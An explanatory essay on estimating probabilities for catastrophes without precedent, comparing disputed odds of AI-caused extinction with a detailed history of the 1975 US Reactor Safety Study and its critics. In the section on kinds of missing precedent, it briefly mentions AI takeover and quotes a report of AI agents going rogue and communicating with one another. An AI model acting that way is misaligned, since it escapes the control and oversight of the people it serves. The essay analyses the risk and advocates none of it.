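# Academic fields that put probabilities on catastrophes without precedent

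## The claim that an event without precedent cannot be given a probability

In the study of risk, an unprecedented event is one that does not appear in the relevant record. Several academic fields publish probabilities for such events. Nuclear engineers estimate how often a reactor will have an accident that no reactor of its type has had. Seismologists and volcanologists do the same for earthquake shaking and eruptions larger than any in their records, and climate scientists estimate the probability of more warming than anyone has measured. One of the first detailed studies of this kind, on American nuclear power plants, came out in 1975.

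AI has recently made it a public question whether such numbers mean anything. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate and AI researcher, gives odds of 10% to 20% that AI will destroy the human race within the next few decades. Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, said on a podcast in September 2026 that the figure was "not grounded on science", as Scribner reported in *Enough predictions* (2026).

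The strong form of the objection is that a probability summarises past cases, such as the number of crashes per million flights or floods per century. On this view, if there are no past cases, a figure such as 10% has no meaning, however eminent the person who offers it.

Yet Huang himself gave a probability when he said that "there is a 0% chance" of an AI doomsday, according to Hong (2026), in *‘They must be doing it for ulterior reasons’*. Zero is a much more confident estimate than 10%. Hinton conceded to CNN in August 2026 that anyone who gives such figures is "really just making a wild guess", a remark that Axios repeated the next month in *Here's how AI could kill us all*. He explained why on the BBC's *Newsnight* that September. According to 凤凰网's *“AI教父”辛顿* (2026), a Chinese report of the interview, Hinton thought 10% was a not unreasonable figure but said that nobody knows how to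 work one out, because people have never before faced a technology that may soon be cleverer than they are.

### What a probability is

In its strong form, the claim holds only if probability is nothing more than past frequency, and most people who study extreme risks don't think it is. *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood* (Beard, Rowe and Fox, 2024) reviews 67 published claims about the chance of human extinction or similar catastrophes, and begins by distinguishing two notions of probability. On the frequency view, a probability is the rate at which something happens over many trials. On the subjective (or Bayesian) view, it is a number for how strongly a person believes something given their evidence. The person starts with a prior belief and revises it by Bayes' rule, multiplying the prior odds of a hypothesis against its rival by how many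 times more likely the new evidence is if the hypothesis is true than if the rival is.

People can in principle assign a subjective probability to an event that has never happened, but doing so is difficult in practice. When evidence is plentiful, two people who start with very different probabilities end up with similar ones. Evidence about human extinction is sparse, as Beard and colleagues point out, so estimates of its probability depend heavily on the prior, the probability a person starts with.

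Even on the frequency view, a record with no events carries some information. Suppose 1,000 identical machines each run for a year and none fails. If the true yearly chance of failure were above 0.3%, a clean record would turn up less than one time in twenty, so an engineer can put a rough ceiling on the rate. That ceiling applies only to machines that resemble the first thousand.

Risk analysts also distinguish two kinds of uncertainty, which Paté-Cornell (2025) explains with a die in *Quantitative Risk Analysis*. A balanced die shows each face with probability 1/6, and more study won't help anyone predict the next throw. This aleatory uncertainty comes from chance variation. If the die may be loaded, the probabilities themselves are uncertain. This epistemic uncertainty comes from lack of knowledge, and a few hundred throws would reduce it.

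In an earlier interview, which Fortune reported in *‘Godfather of AI’ says AI is like a cute tiger cub*, Hinton said that the chance of AI taking control was very likely more than 1% and very likely less than 99%. That is close to a plain statement of epistemic uncertainty. He does claim to know a little about the chance, since he called a figure of only 1% silly on *Newsnight*. But if nobody knows how to make the estimate, it is hard to see what rules out 1%.

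### Narayanan and Kapoor's narrower objection

Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, make a weaker form of the objection. They largely agree that a unique event can in principle be given a probability. They don't mind researchers forecasting human extinction from AI, and they allow that companies may find the forecasts useful, but they object to governments acting on them.

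Narayanan and Kapoor argue from political legitimacy. Someone who offers odds on a horse race doesn't have to justify them, and listeners can ignore them. But a government that restricts what people may do, for instance by stopping developers from releasing AI models openly, has to explain why, and if it acted on a forecaster's probability, the forecaster has to supply the explanation. They think a forecaster could convince a sceptic only with past frequencies, a trusted model, or personal judgment, and they argue that all three fail for AI.

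An insurer estimates a driver's accident risk from the records of similar drivers. Those drivers are the reference class, the set of past cases from which one takes a frequency for a new case. No reference class is uniquely correct, and the two authors describe a spectrum of how well past cases guide an estimate. For a coin toss, they are an excellent guide. For car accidents, the answer might shift by 20% or so with the choice of data, which insurers can tolerate. A country leaving the euro is harder, although the forecasting researcher Philip Tetlock has suggested several classes for it, such as failed negotiations or withdrawals from international agreements. Human extinction caused by AI is the hardest of these cases. People have proposed animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents with mass deaths as reference classes, but none of them bears on whether anyone will build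 a superintelligent machine or lose control of it.

This seems right about the proposed classes, but the paper itself calls the lack of a reference class "a matter of degree, not kind". If so, someone has to decide how poor a class can be before a government should ignore the result, and that decision depends on the policy as much as on the event.

The next route is a model good enough to reason from. Sherlock Holmes, in one of the stories, gives the odds of catching a suspect as exactly two-thirds. He can do so because he has worked out that the man is searching six plaster busts for a hidden jewel, and after that it is a matter of counting. Real life rarely offers anything so tidy, but Narayanan and Kapoor allow one exception among threats to human survival, which is asteroid impact. The estimate has three steps:

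1. Astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts, which give a relationship between the energy of an impact and how often impacts of that energy occur.
2. They extend the relationship to large impacts that nobody has directly observed.
3. Data from nuclear weapons tests, with a few assumptions from physics, show roughly how much energy would raise enough dust to darken the sky and ruin agriculture worldwide. The frequency of impacts above that energy is the answer.

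The second step needs more than data. Beard and colleagues describe the same step for other hazards, and the researchers they cite choose different curves. Some assume a power law, under which each tenfold increase in size makes an event rarer by the same factor. A study of influenza deaths assumes an exponential curve, under which each fixed *addition* to size does so. The choice can change the estimate enormously. Suppose events of size 1 or more happen once a year, and events of size 10 or more once in ten years. Both curves can fit those two facts perfectly, but events of size 100 or more would then happen once a century under the power law and once every hundred billion years under the exponential curve. The asteroid case is respectable because it concerns a purely physical system, so there are grounds outside the data for trusting the extension.

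For AI there is no comparable theory. Some forecasters have estimated how much computing a human-level machine would need by assuming that it must match the human brain. Narayanan and Kapoor call these assumptions far more tenuous than the ones about asteroids, and they add that even a correct answer would leave the question of losing control untouched. Nor has anyone obviously found the equivalent of the small impacts. Roman Yampolskiy, an AI safety researcher, has tried to project AI failures from the record of past ones, but Beard and colleagues note that he did not get a probability out of it. (He does give odds of doom, 99.99% according to Axios, but that exercise did not supply them.)

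The remaining option is personal judgment. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a subjective probability still needs past cases or a theory behind it, and only spares the forecaster from having to spell them out. Forecasters offer their track records instead, but a good record at calling elections would not make anyone believe the same person's prediction that aliens will land next year. Track records are even less useful for rare events, because by Narayanan and Kapoor's calculation a forecaster could habitually overstate tiny risks and no realistic number of scored forecasts would reveal it. They also point out that estimates in a forecasting tournament differed by a factor of 100 or more.

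One objection is that the three routes are less separate than they look. According to the paper, a model cannot estimate the probability that the model itself is wrong, so anyone who wants to allow for that has to guess. This is as true of forecasts about asteroids and reactors as it is of forecasts about AI. Every published figure for an unprecedented event involves some judgment, so the argument has to be about how much.

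The other concerns what follows if the risk cannot be estimated. Narayanan and Kapoor say that restricting AI development is unnecessary and would probably increase the risk. A reader objected in a comment under the essay that if nobody can estimate the risk, nobody can be confident of that either. The essay partly answers this by arguing that high estimates are being used to justify limits on freedom, so the people who want the limits must carry the burden of proof. That is a respectable political principle, but it does not show that the risk is low, and Narayanan and Kapoor do not claim that it does. They recommend policies that would do some good even if the risk turned out to be negligible.

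### Three ways to lack a precedent

"It has never happened" can describe three quite different situations, and people have different evidence to work with in each.

An event without precedent in one kind of system may involve parts similar to those already used in another. The first nuclear power plants had no operating history when engineers designed them, but the US Navy already had reactors in its submarines, and Paté-Cornell notes that these were the best source of experience with similar parts. From the failure rates of parts, an analyst can estimate the probability of an accident nobody has seen. The rule is P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B given A). If a pipe breaks once in 1,000 years, and the backup cooling fails in one out of 100 such breaks, the two happen together once in 100,000 years. The "given A" matters because both failures can have the same cause. If whatever breaks the pipe, such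 as an earthquake, always disables the backup too, the two happen together once in 1,000 years.

In other cases the process is familiar but the event would be larger than any on record, such as the impact of an asteroid big enough to darken the sky. The evidence then consists of smaller events, and the probability estimate depends on the curve used to extrapolate from them.

An event may also lack precedent because nobody has ever seen the process that would cause it. A takeover by machines smarter than people would be such an event, which is the reason Hinton gave for his wild guess. Some people might dispute this classification, perhaps including Hinton himself. In October 2026 he told the Guardian that the idea of AI agents going rogue and communicating with one another had seemed far-fetched a few years earlier, "and it's all happened" (Constantin, *‘We’re creating alien beings’*, 2026).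 If such incidents are small cases of what he fears, they are the start of a record; otherwise, even a long list of them would be little help in estimating the chance of extinction.

### Risk as three questions

A probability also has to refer to a specific event, and public arguments about AI are often unclear about which event they mean. Scribner describes Hinton's 10% to 20% as the chance that AI causes societal collapse. Constantin describes it as the chance that AI wipes out humanity, and in the earlier interview Hinton was speaking of AI taking over. These are different events, and there is no reason to assume they have the same probability.

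Engineers' standard remedy is to divide a question about risk into three, as *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk* (Kaplan and Garrick, 1981) proposed: what can go wrong, how likely is it, and what are the consequences? Each answer is a triplet of a scenario, its likelihood and its consequences, and the risk is the whole set of triplets. An older definition, which TU Delft's engineering textbook still gives alongside the set of scenarios in *Definition of Risk*, is probability multiplied by consequence. This product doesn't distinguish a one-in-ten chance of ten deaths from a one-in-a-million chance of a million deaths, because both come to one expected death, though few people would treat them alike.

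Another weakness of the set of triplets is that it may be incomplete. A scenario that nobody thought of adds nothing to the total, as if its probability were zero. Analysts can learn most of what can go wrong with a familiar hazard from the record, but they have to imagine the scenarios for an event without precedent.

Researchers who estimate these probabilities also have to say what they assume people will do in the meantime. They can leave human action out of an estimate for asteroids, but not out of one for AI, because people build the machines and also try to make them safe. Beard and colleagues generally assume that people will keep reducing a risk about as much as they were when it was assessed, and they suspect that this assumption overstates the danger.

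Four questions help in comparing one estimate with another, whether it concerns a reactor, a volcano or a computer program:

- What had people observed?
- What did they infer from it?
- Who asked for the number? A regulator needs reasons that a gambler doesn't, and Paté-Cornell warns that experts may try to steer a decision towards their own preferences.
- What could have shown it wrong?

The asteroid estimate can be tested long before a large impact, because medium-sized impacts arriving at the wrong rate would count against the curve. Hinton's figure of 10% to 20% has no good test of this kind. Humanity coming through the next few decades unharmed would not refute it, since that is the likely outcome even if the figure is right. Hinton told the Guardian that he was pointing to a serious risk, not predicting anything specific, and that nobody would board a bus with a 10% chance of crashing.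 But people do board buses with a one-in-a-million chance of crashing, so the comparison works only if the 10% is roughly right.

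## How the first reactor risk study reached its number

In 1957 the US Congress was deciding whether the government should cover the public's losses from a nuclear accident, and it needed to know how large those losses could be. The Atomic Energy Commission, a federal agency that both promoted and regulated nuclear power, asked Brookhaven National Laboratory to estimate them. In the commission's report, *Theoretical Possibilities and Consequences of Major Accidents in Large Nuclear Power Plants*, usually called WASH-740, Brookhaven calculated that the worst possible accident at a typical reactor producing 500 megawatts of heat would cause 3,400 deaths and $7 billion in property damage (Wellock, 2021, *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*).

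The Commission also polled experts on how likely such an accident was, and some refused to answer. They feared that giving any figure would encourage the belief that the likelihood could be calculated, according to Bartel (2016) in *WASH-1400 The Reactor Safety Study*. The Commission settled on a chance of around one in a million per reactor-year (one reactor operating for one year), but added that "no one knows now or will ever know" exactly how small it was.

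The refusal was reasonable at the time, because no commercial nuclear plant was yet running in the United States and one serious attempt at a calculation had already failed. In 1953 the head of statistics for General Electric at Hanford, the government's plutonium works, proposed treating a disaster as a chain of small malfunctions and mistakes, estimating the probability of each, and combining the results. This is close to the method that later worked, but General Electric gave up on it within eight months. Its staff couldn't imagine all the paths to failure, and neither its statisticians nor its engineers understood both the reactors and the statistics.

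In 1964 Congress asked for an update of WASH-740. Reactors had grown, so the worst case was now perhaps 45,000 deaths. The Commission hired a contractor, Planning Research Corporation, to estimate how likely major accidents were, which produced two very different answers. According to Wellock, the contractor could conclude from the short operating record only that a reactor would have a major accident at most once every 500 years. This was not reassuring, because a fleet of 1,000 reactors could then have two a year. The contractor also combined judgment, failure data and system diagrams to get a probability between 10^-8 and 10^-16 a year. The lower figure means one accident in ten quadrillion years, about 700,000 times the age of the universe. The Commission's regulatory staff judged the estimates useless, and the Commission did not publish the update.

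The record was short, and the upper limit it put on the risk was too high to be reassuring. Anyone who tried again would therefore need a model, but one that didn't produce figures too low to believe, as the earlier model had.

### Why the Commission tried again

In 1970 Mike Gravel, a senator from Alaska who had already criticised the Commission's nuclear weapons tests, asked to see the unpublished update. The Commission refused but promised a new study. It planned to spend about $200,000 and use a few of its own staff, but they were busy with licence applications and made no progress.

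The pressure grew further in 1971, when a federal court ordered the Commission to consider a wider range of hazards in its environmental statements. The new Environmental Protection Agency also wanted the Commission to justify leaving the worst accidents out of those statements. Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, which favoured nuclear power and was losing its monopoly over the subject, wanted to regain the initiative. Saul Levine, a Commission employee on loan to the committee, suggested requesting a study of both the consequences and the probabilities of major accidents, and the committee did so.

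In March 1972 Stephen Hanauer, a technical adviser at the Commission, met Norman Rasmussen, a professor of nuclear engineering at MIT, to plan the work. Hanauer wondered, "Do we dare undertake such a study till we really know how?" Rasmussen warned of "a significant lack of precision" in the result, but he became the study's director, and Levine ran it day to day.

The Commission, which was paying for the study, hoped for a reassuring result. Its general manager thought the study would bury WASH-740, and James Ramey, an influential commissioner, joked that he was against it if it showed even one death. Wellock records that Rasmussen himself told Congress in September 1973, almost a year before the draft appeared, that he expected the report to be "fairly favorable" to nuclear power. These expectations are a good reason to look at how the team produced its number, though they don't show that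 it was wrong.

### Dividing a rare event into common ones

The *Reactor Safety Study* (1975), also known as WASH-1400, was the first full-scale probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) of nuclear power plants. About 60 people worked on it over three years, at a cost of about four million dollars. During that time Congress abolished the Atomic Energy Commission, so a new regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, published the study. In a PRA, analysts list the ways a system can fail, estimate how likely each failure is and what it would cause, and add up the results.

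The report explains the central idea with a coin. Nobody has seen a fair coin come up heads fifty times in a row, but anyone can use the chance of a single head to calculate the chance of fifty, which is about one in 10^15. The team wanted to calculate the chance of a reactor accident the same way, from the chances of smaller failures. The fuel had never melted in a commercial reactor of the type they were studying, but pipes had broken, pumps had failed to start and operators had made mistakes.

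They began with physics. Almost all the radioactivity in a plant stays inside the fuel unless the fuel melts, and the fuel melts only if it produces heat faster than the cooling removes it. This can happen even after the reactor is switched off, because the radioactive fragments in the fuel continue to give off heat. The cooling can fall short after a loss of coolant, when a pipe or vessel breaks and the water escapes, or after a transient, which is any event that requires the reactor to shut down, such as losing its outside electricity supply.

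Every accident in the study starts with one of these kinds of initiating event. For the pressurised-water reactor, the more common American design, the team estimated the chance of a break wider than six inches at 1 in 10,000 per reactor-year, and of one between half an inch and two inches at 1 in 1,000. It put transients at about ten a year.

The team then drew an event tree, a diagram that follows an initiating event forward through the success or failure of each safety system. A simplified tree in the report begins with a large pipe break and asks four questions:

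1. Is there electric power?
2. Does the emergency core cooling work?
3. Do the systems that remove radioactivity from the air inside the building work?
4. Does the containment, the nearly leak-tight building around the reactor, hold?

With two answers to each question, there are sixteen paths through the tree. But none of the other systems can work without electricity, so the tree needs no further branches after a power failure, which removes about half the paths. The frequency of any remaining path is the frequency of the pipe break multiplied by the probability of each failure along it. These probabilities depend on what has already gone wrong, so the same system can have different failure probabilities on different branches.

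One of the most important paths for the pressurised-water reactor starts with a small break, which has a probability of 1 in 1,000 per year, after which the emergency system fails to inject water. The team estimated the probability of this path at 9 in a million per year. That implies the injection system fails slightly less than once in 100 attempts, an ordinary rate for machinery. The estimate for the whole path is small because it is the product of two fairly ordinary probabilities.

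The trees simplified real accidents. The team usually counted a partly failed system as fully failed, and it counted a partly melted core as fully melted, because it could not reliably calculate what happens in between. These simplifications push the estimate up, so the team went back and tried to correct the overestimate for the paths that mattered most.

### Where the failure probabilities came from

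Hardly anyone had statistics on how often an entire emergency cooling system fails, so the team drew a fault tree, a diagram that works backward from a system's failure to the combinations of component failures that would cause it. Bell Labs had devised the technique in 1962 for the American missile programme.

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's report illustrates the method with the electricity supply to the safety systems. These systems need alternating current to run their equipment and direct current to run their controls, so losing either disables them. When either of two failures is enough, the analyst adds their probabilities. If each is 0.001, the total is 0.002, ignoring the tiny chance that both happen at once. The alternating current fails only if the outside grid and the plant's diesel generators both fail. When both failures are necessary, the analyst multiplies their probabilities,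 provided the failures are independent. The analyst keeps breaking failures down this way until reaching ones for which records exist.

The nuclear industry had only a few hundred reactor-years of records, too few to give meaningful failure rates for most components, so the team also used data from coal and oil power stations, chemical plants and other industries. This assumes that a valve in a chemical plant fails about as often as one in a reactor. That may well be true in normal operation, but in a serious accident the reactor's valve could be surrounded by radiation and very hot steam, and there were few data on how valves behave in those conditions. The team asked specialists in component reliability how much worse the valves would do, and used their judgments to raise the failure rates and widen the uncertainty.

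The team also included mistakes by operators and by the people who test and maintain the equipment. In many systems, these contributed more to the estimated chance of failure than mechanical faults did. After a large pipe break, for instance, operators had to realign the cooling system once it had injected its first supply of water. The estimated chance that this later stage would fail depended mostly on how likely they were to do this wrong. The team checked whether the same person would perform several of the actions on a path, since someone who has misunderstood the situation may get all of them wrong.

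Drawing the diagrams also took judgment. The report says that two analysts are likely to draw different fault trees for the same system, although both trees may be logically correct and give the same answer. At some point each analyst has to stop and assume that whatever remains is too unlikely to matter.

### Two pumps and a shared cause

These estimates are small because they come from multiplying probabilities, which is also how they go wrong. Suppose a plant has two emergency pumps, either of which can cool the reactor, and each fails 1 time in 100 when needed. If the failures are independent, both pumps fail 1 time in 10,000.

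Now suppose that a tenth of each pump's failures have a cause that always disables both, such as a maintenance crew that assembles both pumps incorrectly. This is a common-cause failure, which the report calls a common-mode failure. The calculation has two parts:

- The shared cause disables both pumps with probability 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001.
- The other failures coincide by chance with probability 0.009 × 0.009 = 0.000081.

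These add up to 0.001081, or about 1 in 930. The pair is now nearly eleven times more likely to fail, even though each pump is as reliable as before.

If the plant needs the pumps once a century, treating their failures as independent gives a loss of cooling once in a million years, but including the shared cause gives one about every 93,000 years.

Adding more identical pumps helps little if a shared cause can disable them all. If pumps failed independently, the probability that all of them fail would be one in a million per demand with three pumps and 10^-16 with eight. But if the shared cause disables all three, the true probability stays near 1 in 1,000. According to Bartel, the Atomic Energy Commission came to think that Planning Research's figures had failed because common causes were so hard to estimate.

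General Electric had produced a similar number in a dispute that began in 1969 over how often a reactor would fail to shut down after a transient. The company put the odds at less than 1 in 400 trillion, which Hanauer called "nonsense". E. P. Epler, a consultant to the Commission's safety advisers, thought that shutdown would fail about once in 1,000 attempts when failures with a common cause were included. One such failure had already happened in West Germany, where a single manufacturing defect disabled a reactor's shutdown relays. Rasmussen's team later put the failure of the shutdown systems in its pressurised-water reactor at about 1 in 25,000, which is 25 times lower than Epler's estimate but plausible enough to debate.

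Rasmussen's team called common causes the most uncertain area of the study. There were too many possible interactions to examine one by one, so the team looked for links at every stage. If one system's failure would disable another, the team treated both as lost in the event tree. Where components might share an unknown weakness, the team calculated the most it could add to the accident probability, and investigated further only if that amount was large enough to matter. This is a sensible way to limit the work, though it depends on the analysts setting the maximum high enough.

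The search sometimes found a real weakness. In the pressurised-water reactor, two valves in a row separated the main cooling system, at 2,250 pounds per square inch, from an emergency system designed for only 600. If one valve failed open, nobody would notice, and the plant would then depend entirely on the other. If that valve burst too, the emergency system would almost certainly rupture, and radioactivity would escape through a building outside the containment. The team estimated the probability of this accident at about 4 in a million per year, and found that it accounted for most of the probability of the plant's large releases. Testing each valve every month would make the accident about 20 times less likely, and would be worth doing even if the estimate of 4 in a million were badly wrong.

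### How uncertainty passed through the calculation

The team did not know the failure rates precisely, so for most components it gave a range in which the highest plausible rate was 10 or 100 times the lowest, and in a few cases 1,000 times. For example, a central value of 1 in 1,000 with a factor of 3 either way gives a range from about 1 in 3,000 to about 1 in 330.

To find out how these ranges affected the final figures, the team used a Monte Carlo calculation. The computer picks a random value from each component's range, works through the tree with those values and records the answer, then repeats the process many times with new values. The spread of the answers shows how uncertain the result is, given those ranges. Errors in many small contributions tend to cancel out, but when one uncertain number dominates a path, its uncertainty carries through to the result. In accidents that began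 with a large pipe break, most of the uncertainty came from the frequency of the break.

A Monte Carlo calculation carries through only the uncertainty in its inputs, so it can't show whether the tree is right or whether the input ranges are too narrow. According to Bartel, a review panel later decided that the team had considerably underestimated its uncertainties.

In at least one place, the team used a rule of thumb to handle uncertainty. It sorted releases from the pressurised-water reactor into nine categories, but was unsure how much radioactivity each accident would release. It therefore moved 10% of each category's probability into the next larger category and 10% into the next smaller one. In one category, the accidents the team had identified had a combined probability of less than one in a million per year, but the published figure was 6 in a million, mostly because of probability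 moved in from a much likelier neighbouring category. The reason for choosing 10% rather than 3% or 30% is unclear, but the rule was published, so a critic could change it and redo the calculation.

### From melted fuel to deaths

A melted core does not necessarily harm anyone outside the plant. In the study, the molten fuel would most likely melt through the concrete floor into the ground, where the soil would trap most of the radioactivity. The consequences depended on how much radioactivity escaped into the air, the weather and who was downwind. The team multiplied the probabilities of the three because it considered them reasonably independent. For example, the number of people living near a plant doesn't affect whether its pipes break.

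The study drew 90 weather samples from a year of hourly records at each of six typical sites and gave every sample the same probability. It then used a standard model of how a plume spreads through the air to calculate the concentrations of 54 radioactive substances at each distance from the plant. It took population figures from the census for 68 existing or planned reactor sites, dividing the land around each into sixteen wedges. It assumed that people downwind within about 25 miles would evacuate, and based their speed on evacuations after other kinds of emergency. Lastly, it converted radiation doses into deaths. A whole-body dose of 510 rads, for example, would kill half the people who received it.

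The study covered 140,000 combinations of release, weather and population. Earlier studies had usually assumed bad weather and a crowded area. The team found that such conditions could make an accident 100 to 1,000 times worse but were also rarer by roughly the same factor.

### What the study found, and what the record could support

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission reported that each reactor had about a 1 in 20,000 chance per year of a core melt. Across the 100 reactors it expected by about 1980, that meant a 1 in 200 chance of a core melt each year. It considered its accident probabilities uncertain by a factor of 5 either way, which for a core melt would mean a chance per reactor of anywhere from 1 in 4,000 to 1 in 100,000 per year.

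Most melts would kill nobody in the short term. The last column below shows the study's figures for deaths divided by its figure for melts.

| Early deaths | Chance per reactor per year | Chance per year for 100 reactors | Share of core melts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 or more | 1 in 3 million | 1 in 30,000 | 1 in 150 |
| 100 or more | 1 in 10 million | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 500 |
| 1,000 or more | 1 in 100 million | 1 in 1 million | 1 in 5,000 |

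The largest accident in the study would kill 3,300 people within about a year, with an estimated probability of about one in a billion per reactor per year. The team estimated later cancers separately, and severe accidents could cause many.

The figure for melts surprised the people who had ordered the study. In May 1973, before doing much work on fault trees, Rasmussen had given the Commission a rough estimate of one in a million for a core melt with serious effects on health, which helped to win Ramey over. The draft of August 1974 put the chance of a core melt at 1 in 17,000. Wellock describes the early figure as more judgment than method, and thinks the later one ended regulators' attachment to "one in a million". But the two figures are not quite for the same event. The final estimate for an accident that kills ten or more people is below one in a million, so Rasmussen's guess was not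 far from the model's later result for deadly accidents. The study found that melts were much more frequent than people had assumed and usually much less harmful. They were also more likely to start with a small pipe break or a human error than with the huge break that designers had worried about. An agency that wanted only reassurance would not have chosen to hear that melts were more frequent, which is some evidence that the sponsors' hopes did not alone determine the result.

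How much of this could the operating record have shown without the model? Commercial reactors of this type had run for some 200 reactor-years with no melts. If melts happen at a rate of r per reactor-year, the chance of seeing none in 200 reactor-years is e^(−200r). This falls to 5% when 200r is about 3, so the 95% upper limit is 3/200, or one melt in about 67 reactor-years. (The same rule, 3 divided by the number of trials, gave the 0.3% ceiling for the thousand machines.)

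The upper limit of 3/200 is 300 times the study's estimate of 1 in 20,000, so the record was compatible with that estimate but also with much worse figures. At the study's rate, the chance of 200 reactor-years without a meltdown is 99%. At ten times that rate it is still 90%, so the record was little help in distinguishing the two rates. Lowering the upper limit to 1 in 20,000 by experience alone would take 60,000 reactor-years without a meltdown, or 600 years for a fleet of 100 reactors.

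The rest came from the model, which drew on long experience with pumps, valves and pipes that the reactor record left out. But the estimate holds only if the trees combined those parts correctly. The team could check some of the middle steps against experience, but not the final figure. It reported that its estimates for entire systems closely matched measured failure rates where those existed.

### The accidents that nobody thought of

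Adding up accident paths gives the right total only if the list is complete. General Electric's failure in 1953 came partly from not imagining all the paths. The worry about missing paths was still obvious enough in 1975 that the report's summary includes it among its questions and answers.

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission acknowledged that there was "no way of proving that all possible accident sequences" were in the study. But the team thought it unlikely that it had missed one that would change the overall risk much. It had more than 20 years of earlier safety analysis to draw on, and it had screened thousands of possible accident paths. The team also knew where all the significant radioactivity in a plant was, that a large release required the fuel to melt, and what could make fuel melt.

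The physics of a reactor limits the kinds of accident that can happen, which is a better argument for the study's completeness than an assurance that the analysts had been thorough. An earthquake, a fire or a confused operator can melt the fuel only by upsetting the balance between heat and cooling. The event trees already cover loss of coolant and transients, so a new way for a reactor to fail doesn't need a new place on the diagram.

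The team estimated the probability that emergency cooling would fail by adding up the probabilities of the causes it had thought of. If it had missed a cause, the list of accidents would still be complete, but one of the probabilities on it would be too low. The checks against measured failure rates offer some protection, since real pumps also fail from causes that nobody has imagined. But those checks covered only certain systems, mostly in ordinary conditions.

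The team knowingly left at least one cause, sabotage, out of its calculation. Many people had asked the team to cover it, but the team could find no convincing way to estimate how probable an attack was. Part of the difficulty in estimating this is that a saboteur who understands the plant can choose which systems to disable together, so failure rates from ordinary breakdowns are little guide. The team also argued that a plant would be hard to sabotage badly enough to harm many people. The figure of 1 in 20,000 therefore covers only accidents.

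## How the reactor numbers fared against reviewers and real accidents

In March 1977 Morris Udall, the Arizona congressman whose committee oversaw nuclear policy, held hearings on the Reactor Safety Study. He disliked that supporters of a law capping nuclear companies' liability for accidents had used the study to help pass it. Udall wanted an independent group to write a new summary, but according to Bartel the Nuclear Regulatory Commission turned the request into a technical review. It appointed seven experts, including past critics and defenders of the study, under Harold Lewis, a physicist at the University of California, Santa Barbara.

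After a year's work, Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978) judged the method sound in *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* and urged the commission to use it more. They also defended using subjective probabilities for individual steps, provided the people who supplied them knew the equipment and the report labelled these probabilities clearly. But they thought Rasmussen's team had claimed far more precision than it had achieved. They couldn't tell whether the estimate of one core melt in 20,000 reactor-years was too high or too low, but they were sure the stated uncertainty, a factor of 5 either way, was too small, though they offered no figure of their own.

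### Why the range was too narrow

The calculation that annoyed the reviewers most concerned three neighbouring control rods in a boiling-water reactor. (Control rods slide into the core to stop the nuclear reaction.) A single rod fails to go in about once in 10,000 attempts. The team made two models of how all three might fail:

- If the rods fail independently, the probability is 10^-4 multiplied by itself three times, or 10^-12.
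- If one in every hundred single failures has a cause that stops all three rods, the probability is 10^-6.

The team did not know which of the two figures was closer to the truth, so it multiplied them and took the square root, which gives 10^-9. An ordinary average is about 5 × 10^-7, 500 times higher. Lewis and colleagues wrote that the arbitrariness of this method "boggles the mind". The first model was too optimistic to give a useful lower bound, and nobody had a reason to think that the truth lay midway between the two figures on a logarithmic scale.

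The reviewers compared this with an estimate from operating records. In 659 reactor-years, the commission's staff counted one shutdown system that a test had found inoperable. With monthly tests, a broken system would go unnoticed for about two weeks on average, so a system would be inoperable about 0.006% of the time. That is four to five times the study's estimate. An estimate from one failure is very rough, but it suggests that the final error was much smaller than the factor of 500 might imply.

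A range that is too narrow can lead planners to underestimate the expected number of accidents, even if its median is right. The study's central figures were medians, so the true rate was supposed to be as likely to lie above them as below. The average over all the possible rates is higher than the median, because a rate five times the median adds many more accidents than a rate one-fifth of the median removes. Suppose the range covers 90% of the probability and follows the distribution the team normally used, a bell-shaped curve on a logarithmic scale. If the range extends a factor of 5 either way, a median of 1 in 20,000 has an average of about 1 in 12,000. If it extends a factor of 25, the average is about 1 in 3,000.

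The industry agreed that the range was too narrow but thought the estimate itself was probably too high. Science Applications, Inc.'s *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review of the Reactor Safety*, a report for the utilities' research institute, concluded that the study's average was most likely 12 times too high and could be too low by a factor of 4 at most. It also estimated that the error bars were too narrow by a factor of 13.

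The team also had less evidence for its fault trees than it had suggested. It had defended them with 50 cases in which the predicted failure rate was within a factor of 4 of the observed rate. The reviewers pointed out that these cases involved simple devices, such as meters and switches, whose failure rate depends on one component with a known rate. Accurate predictions for such devices are little evidence that an analyst has correctly combined the failure rates of hundreds of components.

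The team also examined only two reactors in detail and applied the results to about 100. The boiling-water reactor it chose had an automatic pump trip, which cut the estimated chance of a core melt after a failed shutdown by a factor of ten. Many other reactors lacked this device in 1975.

### Fires, earthquakes and people

On 22 March 1975, while the team was finishing its report, a fire broke out at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama. It burned for seven hours and affected more than 1,600 cables, including 628 that were important to safety. At the worst point, operators had lost control of all eleven valves that kept the pressure low, and their only source of water was a small pump meant for the control rods. They regained control of the valves in time. The study had not identified fire as an important way for an accident to start.

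The reviewers doubted that fires and earthquakes added as little risk as the team claimed. For earthquakes, the team had reasoned that at least two safety systems would have to fail, and used the square-root method to estimate how often they would fail together, even though an earthquake shakes the whole plant at once. The team had also forgotten to multiply by the number of possible pairs of systems. Two researchers at the University of California, Los Angeles, who allowed for mistakes in design and construction, had found that earthquakes might add substantially to the risk.

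Human error was harder to judge, because people can make an accident better as well as worse. A worker started the Browns Ferry fire, and the operators then saved the reactor by improvising. The reviewers thought the study probably gave too little weight to such improvisation, but they also suspected that it left out some serious human errors, and they saw no way to weigh one against the other. According to Bartel, they also found the study's assumptions about evacuation unrealistic and overly optimistic, which could have made its estimate of deaths too low.

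Outside experts might have caught more of these faults if they had been able to follow the calculations. The report was nearly a foot thick and had no index, and they had little time to comment on the draft before the final version came out. One company told the reviewers that 34 of the 45 deficiencies it had counted in the draft were still in the final version. The executive summary, the only part most people read, compared early deaths from reactor accidents with deaths from other causes and mostly left out the later cancers. Several critics had asked the team to at least label the figures "early fatalities", but the team did not.

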